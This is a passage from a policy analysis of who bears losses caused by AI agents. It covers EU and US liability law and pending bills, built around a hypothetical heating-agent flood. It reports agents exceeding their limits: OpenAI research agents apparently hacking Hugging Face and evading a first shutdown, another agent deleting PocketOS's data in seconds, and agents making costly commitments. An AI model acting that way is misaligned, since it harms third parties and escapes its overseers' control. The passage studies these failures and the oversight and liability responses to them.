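Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and work with outside investigators. Without a figure for those costs, nobody can calculate OpenAI's share of the loss.

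OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, worth between $4 million and $15 million according to experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Some of that may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer said the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. Forlini suggests that OpenAI's handling of the incident could affect its share price when it goes public. That would give its owners a reason to prevent another incident even if no court ordered them to pay.

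Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, decided not to sue. Instead, he asked OpenAI to provide $100 million in computing power for developers and researchers working on cybersecurity tools, TechSpot reported. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and most of the benefit would go to others.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

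California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, asking a court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer faces the same problem, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Like Shavell's proposed payments to the state, giving up profits would make carelessness more expensive without necessarily compensating the victim.

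### Measuring oversight from the outside

Neither incident shows how much the companies were spending on oversight beforehand. OpenAI's 3 million processor hours went into an investigation that earlier monitoring might have made unnecessary. Delangue told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why a leading developer would not constantly monitor its agents' logs, which he considered basic practice. His comment suggests that OpenAI lacked a cheap precaution, but he was the victim and did not know OpenAI's budget.

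OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company expanded its monitoring after studying this failure, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the system would catch an unfamiliar failure.

Contract terms also don't show how closely each party monitors an agent in practice. A developer that owes customers almost nothing may still monitor carefully to protect its reputation, while a user who is responsible for every action may never look at the logs. The Index has a similar gap, because a company can have good controls it does not publish, or publish a policy its staff do not follow.

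More useful figures would include the number of alerts each person handles, the share of agents under monitoring and the time from an alert to a complete stop in an unannounced drill. The time should run to a complete stop because an initial shutdown can miss some models. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the intrusion, but on July 29 they shut down another version that they had missed.

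Investigators may be able to get some of this information. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Those records could show whether anyone weighed the drawbacks of stopping the test on June 27 against the harm that continuing it might do to other companies.

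## Laws and proposals that assign the losses of AI agents

A developer's contract can limit what its customer recovers, but normally not what an outsider may claim. Outsiders' claims depend on liability law, which is changing in Europe and under debate in the United States.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the rules. A property company uses an agent to run the heating in its apartment buildings. The company built the agent itself around an open-weight model that it runs on its own computers, and the agent does not need anyone's approval to act. One freezing night, the agent wrongly concludes that a building is closed for repairs and turns off the heat. Ten hours later, the pipes burst and flood the house next door.

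Repairs cost the neighbor $300,000, and the company can pay only $120,000. An employee could have stopped the agent in a minute, but nobody was watching. The model's developer, which gives away the weights and sells access to a hosted version, could not see or stop this agent.

### Control through updates in the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without showing that anyone was careless. It applies to products that go on the market or into first use after December 8, 2026. According to its preamble, software counts as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet.

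A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer has control if it authorizes a change to the product or is able to supply updates.

Suppose a hosted model is safe in January, but criminals find a new way to trick it in May and the developer does not fix the weakness. If an agent using the model causes a fire in June, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe in January. A developer that could no longer supply updates would have a better defense.

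This resembles the *Fleet Factors* test for lenders, because an unused ability is enough for liability. But being able to update a product is different from being able to halt it. Retraining a model may take weeks, while a cloud host that can shut down an agent in seconds may be unable to change the model. The directive therefore encourages developers to maintain their products more than it encourages anyone to monitor those products.

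Courts will have to decide how the test applies to published weights. The developer can always publish a corrected model, which might count as being able to supply updates, but cannot make anyone install it.

In the burst-pipe case, the property company would count as a manufacturer because it developed the agent for its own use. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a component. The neighbor could then claim the full $300,000 from either of them, and so could recover from the developer what the company cannot pay.

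The developer might avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the company's design of the agent. It could also argue that the directive does not cover its model, because free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. That argument would be strong for a university but weaker for a developer that uses free weights to attract paying customers.

### Losses the directive leaves out

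The directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any of these kinds of damage.

The neighbor's house qualifies under the directive. But the garden-shop suppliers, PocketOS and Hugging Face would have received nothing even if the directive had applied to them, because they are businesses. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a sponsorship he could not afford, would also have received nothing, because he lost only money. Compensation for many of the losses that AI agents have caused so far would therefore still depend on contracts and other national laws.

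The directive helps claimants more in the cases it does cover. Contracts cannot limit what the injured person recovers. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to disprove this.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

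These duties closely match the access, information and authority that make up halting capacity. Breaking them can lead to a fine even if nobody is hurt. The Act doesn't compensate victims, but it can help them win claims under the Product Liability Directive. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The duties have not yet taken effect. In June 2026 the EU delayed them until December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as education and the administration of justice, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duties also cover only high-risk systems, so they would almost certainly not apply to an agent that orders compost.

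*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's approach to oversight does not suit systems meant to work largely without people. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An overseer might approve any one of these discounts without noticing that the business was losing money.

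An agent can also act too fast for anyone to stop it, as when one deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds. But Article 14 requires safeguards that match a system's risks and autonomy, and a regulator could read that as requiring a delay before irreversible actions, so that a person has time to intervene. Speed is therefore a stronger objection to relying on a person to monitor the agent than to Article 14 as a whole.

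### Agency law and product liability in the United States

American agency law makes an employer liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work. A worker usually counts as an employee if the firm has the right to control how they do the job. A firm that hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is usually not liable.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court could use this test only as an analogy. The property company resembles an employer because it set the agent's task and permissions, while the developer had no right to control the agent. Leaving the agent unwatched would not protect the company, because the test depends on the company's right to control the work. But the company might be protected if it hired an outside firm and let that firm decide how to run the heating.

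Victims could hold the developer liable under product liability law, though with difficulty. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that American law is strictest about manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. Most AI errors come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design, so the victim must generally show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists open-source release among the limits on the scope of product liability.

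Herbosch would treat some harm from bad training data like a manufacturing defect. When the cause is uncertain, Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice. If proper testing would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing the $300,000 flood, the neighbor would recover $90,000. The rule would give the developer some reason to test its model even when nobody could prove that testing would have prevented the harm.

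### The 2026 debate in Washington

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He said on September 25 that it was not yet time for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers safety controls on agents.

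Bessent's remark points to the developer, while Ferguson's comparison points to whoever gave the instruction, often the deployer. Neither settles who should pay when an agent does something nobody asked for. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

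Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

| Proposal | Main rule | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers are liable for defective AI products, and deployers for misuse or unauthorized changes | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and sent to the Judiciary Committee |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers must take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
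| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most advanced models must be able to slow, suspend or shut them down | Introduced in the House in July 2026; still awaiting passage on August 6 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI firms owe a duty of care, and the government can block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reckless operators, and developers without reasonable safeguards, are liable for hacking by agents | Announced October 1, 2026 |
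| CLAIM Act | Developers are liable for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The AI LEAD Act would reach developers most directly through product liability. Deployers could ask a court to dismiss claims against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the burst-pipe case, the court might release the company even though it could have stopped the agent, leaving the claim with a developer that had no way to stop it. The company could lose this protection if it had misused or modified the model. But open-weight licenses usually permit modification, so the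 parties might dispute whether a change was "unauthorized."

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that a developer could face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The bill would not help the neighbor, because the heating agent did not hack anything. Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

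Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is the closest of these proposals to strict liability for developers. The draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws, so it could remove some protections as well as add them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

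Outsiders can sue only if they can find out who ran the agent. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would direct a federal standards agency to write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, so a careless operator could ignore them.

### Making the developer pay

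Herbosch argues that the developer is generally the cheapest cost avoider because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards. It can also spread the cost of safety across its customers through its prices. Other parties may struggle to find defects in a system they cannot understand.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model state bill that would apply this reasoning to disasters. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and a victim could recover the whole loss from any such developer in the chain. Under the bill's full text, it would be no defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill would not help the neighbor, because a flooded house would not count as a catastrophe.

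The strongest objection to making developers pay for all losses is that many failures depend on choices they cannot see. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing its error rate. If only the developer were liable, the doctor would have less reason to check the tool's advice, and the developer might withhold a flawed but useful product.

Open weights make this objection stronger. A developer that hosts its model can charge careless customers more or suspend their accounts. The developer in the burst-pipe case can do neither, because it gives the weights away for free and does not know that the property company exists.

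### Shifting liability as autonomy rises

Another proposal would move liability from the user to the developer as the agent becomes more autonomous. A user who reads and approves every action can catch mistakes, but a passenger in a driverless car cannot. Herbosch similarly argues that users' responsibility should depend on how well they can make informed decisions about using a system. Britain's vehicle law takes a similar approach.

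But deployers often choose how much autonomy to give an agent. Suppose that having an employee approve every heating shutdown costs the property company $20,000 a year and cuts the expected harm to outsiders from $100,000 to $40,000. If the company bears 80 percent of the harm when someone approves shutdowns and 20 percent when nobody does, its expected cost is $52,000 with the approval step and $20,000 without it. The company will remove the step, and the combined cost to the company and outsiders will rise from $60,000 to $100,000.

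A better version would shift liability only for autonomy that the deployer could not reasonably limit. The developer should bear more of the loss if the agent has no setting for approvals, but a deployer that switched approvals off should not benefit from doing so.

### Holding the deployer fully liable

A deployer profits from the agent's work and is usually easier for a victim to find than the developer. If the deployer had to pay for all the harm, it could monitor the agent closely, choose a safer model or bargain with its suppliers to share the loss.

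Most deployers have little power to pass losses back to a developer with a liability cap, and someone who downloads free weights may never negotiate with the developer. The deployer may also be unable to pay a judgment. In the property company's case, this rule makes the party that could have halted the agent liable, but the neighbor would still lose $180,000. Compulsory insurance could cover that loss.

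### Dividing losses by the risk each party can control

Under the division that *Delegation Rights* favors, the property company would be responsible for the agent's permissions and the lack of monitoring, and the developer for weaknesses it should have found or disclosed. Both would then have a reason to take care.

The main objection is that someone has to prove who controlled what. Some risks arise only when the company's software interacts with the developer's model, and each firm could blame the other. Suppose a court assigns 60 percent of the $300,000 loss to the company and 40 percent to the developer, and each owes only its own share. If the company pays only $120,000 of its $180,000 share, the neighbor is $60,000 short even after the developer pays its full $120,000.

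The court could instead let the neighbor collect the full amount from either firm, as the EU directive does when both are liable. The developer would then cover the missing $60,000. That protects the neighbor, but it makes the developer pay more because the company lacks money, which the developer could not control.

### Paying victims from a fund

A no-fault fund would compensate victims without requiring them to prove who was responsible. The EU directive allows member states to use such schemes, preferably funded without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent. Herbosch sees a broader case for society to bear part of the risk, because early use of AI may bring future benefits that today's developers and users cannot capture.

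A fund can weaken the incentive to take care. If 10,000 deployers shared the cost of the flood equally, the property company would pay only $30. The fund could charge more to firms with bad records, but those firms might then hide failures, as some employers hide injuries. The fund could also pay the neighbor and then recover the money from the company, which would preserve more of the incentive as long as the company could pay.

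A fund and a liability rule serve different purposes, so lawmakers could use both. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, an American advocacy group, calls for more research on combining approaches to liability for AI agents.

### Who would pay for the flood

The table applies each proposal to the burst-pipe case in its simplest form.

| Rule | Who pays the $300,000 | Could that party have halted the agent? | Who gains by giving up control? |
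|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The company, and the developer if its model was defective and not exempt | The company could; the developer could not | A developer that stops being able to supply updates |
| Strict liability for the developer | The developer | No | Nobody, but the company has little reason to watch the agent |
| Liability that rises with autonomy | Mostly the developer | No | A company that removes its approval steps |
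| Full liability for the deployer | The company pays $120,000; the neighbor bears the rest | Yes | A company that can pass the agent to a poorer operator |
| Division by control | The company and the developer | Only the company | Any party that can avoid having control |
| No-fault fund | All the firms that pay into the fund | Mostly no | Nobody, though watching the agent earns little |

### Rules that reward giving up control

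A rule that divides losses by control is most dangerous if courts look only at what each party could do on the night of the failure. The developer would then benefit from having published the weights, and the property company from never having installed an alarm. Courts could avoid this by considering the control each party could reasonably have had. An alarm might cost the property company a few hundred dollars, so not having one should count against it.

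Under the EU directive, developers gain less by giving up the ability to update their products. They would still be liable for defects that existed at release, unless nobody could have discovered them at the time. But a developer that can still supply updates has this defense only if the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as the developer kept that ability. A weakness that scientists first discover two years after release could therefore make a developer liable if it can still update its model, but not if it gave up that ability at release.

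The Future of Life Institute's separate bill on product liability covers people and firms with day-to-day authority over developing or releasing models, but leaves out passive investors and lenders. Like the protection American environmental law gives lenders, this exclusion encourages investment but could give cautious investors a similar reason to stay out of safety decisions.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest way for a developer to give up the ability to halt it. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open-source developers should face the same standards as others, with a narrow exception for noncommercial research. That would remove an advantage of giving up control, but could discourage useful releases. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, saying that these models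 improve transparency and help defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyze the attack on its systems, which supports the point about defense.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and developers could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A developer could not escape liability by giving up the switch, because it could be penalized for doing so. But no developer can shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, so a strict reading of this duty could prevent the release of the most advanced open-weight models.

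Lawmakers who want to keep open weights available could instead make developers liable for losses they could have foreseen when they published the weights. In the burst-pipe case, the developer might bear some of the loss if its tests had shown that the model often misread building records and it released the model without a warning. If it had tested the model properly and disclosed its weaknesses, the loss would fall on the property company, which could have set an alarm for falling temperatures.
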